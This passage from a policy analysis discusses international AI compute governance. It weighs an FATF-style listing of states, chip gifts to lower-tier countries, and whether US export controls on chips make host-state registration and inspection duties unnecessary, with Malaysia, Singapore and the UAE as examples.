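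Critics say the burden falls mainly on poorer states. When banks drop customers to avoid risk, migrant workers may struggle to send money home. Barclays, for instance, decided in 2013 to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company many Somalis relied on for remittances. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list, although the FATF's reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for company ownership records in 2016.

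The FATF responded in October 2024 by focusing its listing process on its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It now usually leaves out the poorest countries unless they pose a significant risk. This moves it partway from a state trigger towards a size trigger.

Most countries that have to meet the FATF's standards have no direct vote on them, which is almost the reverse of a tiered design. A lower-tier state in an AI agreement would have a say in its own duties, so it would have less cause to complain that others had imposed them.

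Chip suppliers and lenders could respond to an AI list as banks respond to the FATF's. A Malaysian banker told The Straits Times that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". But a listing may do the least harm to the richest hosts. The UAE was on the FATF's grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, yet foreign direct investment there rose by about a third in 2023, according to United Nations figures.

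### Paying for duties with computing power

Lower-tier states could object that they didn't create the risk and would be doing unpaid work for the countries that did. They also have reason to distrust the process. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its AI convention, but Schwab and colleagues note that none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. The region where Chinese companies rent most of their foreign chips therefore had no part in the negotiations. Still, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in the study, so not all lower-tier states oppose strict rules.

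Duties without benefits may also be unenforceable. An empty register could mean that a state has no large clusters, that it can't afford the staff to look for them, or that it is hiding some. Other governments would find it hard to justify punishing states in all three cases.

Supplier states could offer chips in exchange. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agreement whose members would get technical help managing their AI systems, while export controls would limit outsiders' access to advanced hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule made a similar offer, a doubled cap (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), but BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted.

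A gift of chips would have to be large to stop a determined haven. Giving 1,000 H100s, worth $25 million, to each of 90 lower-tier states would cost supplier states $2.25 billion. Each gift might well cover a register and a few customs officers, but it wouldn't outweigh a $100 million fee for hosting one prohibited run. It would also create a cluster above the 758 threshold, which the recipient would have to register and open to inspectors.

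The right to buy chips matters more to a state that already has an industry that needs them. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times, and most of the AI projects need American chips. A reputation for good oversight might also attract customers. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school INSEAD, told The National that the UAE could gain a competitive advantage from data centres that had proved extremely safe. Such a reputation is more likely to attract banks and hospitals that rent computing power than to attract a developer trying to avoid a test.

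### Whether chip controls make the duties unnecessary

If supplier states can attach any condition to a sale of chips, as Belfield proposes, the host state may not need to promise anything. The American rules already work partly this way. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier has to tell foreign buyers that they must follow American customer-checking guidance and get permission for some later changes in use. Malaysia and Singapore cooperated within days of the November rule, without a treaty.

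But suppliers need help from the host. American officials could inspect Megaspeed's site because Singapore let them in. Malaysia wants the United States to name the buyers, and the United States wants Malaysia to find out what happened to the chips. Each government has part of the record, and registration and inspection duties would give suppliers reliable access to the host's part.

Supply controls also rest on uncertain law. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. If an American court agreed that BIS lacked that authority, it could strike down the conditions on data centres' services, while a host's own duty to check customers would stay in force.

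The supplier may also not want to use its leverage, as Washington's exemption for American companies shows. Under a duty to refuse barred training, Malaysia could stop an American developer from training an untested model in Johor, but it probably wouldn't without Washington's support, because the United States supplies its chips.
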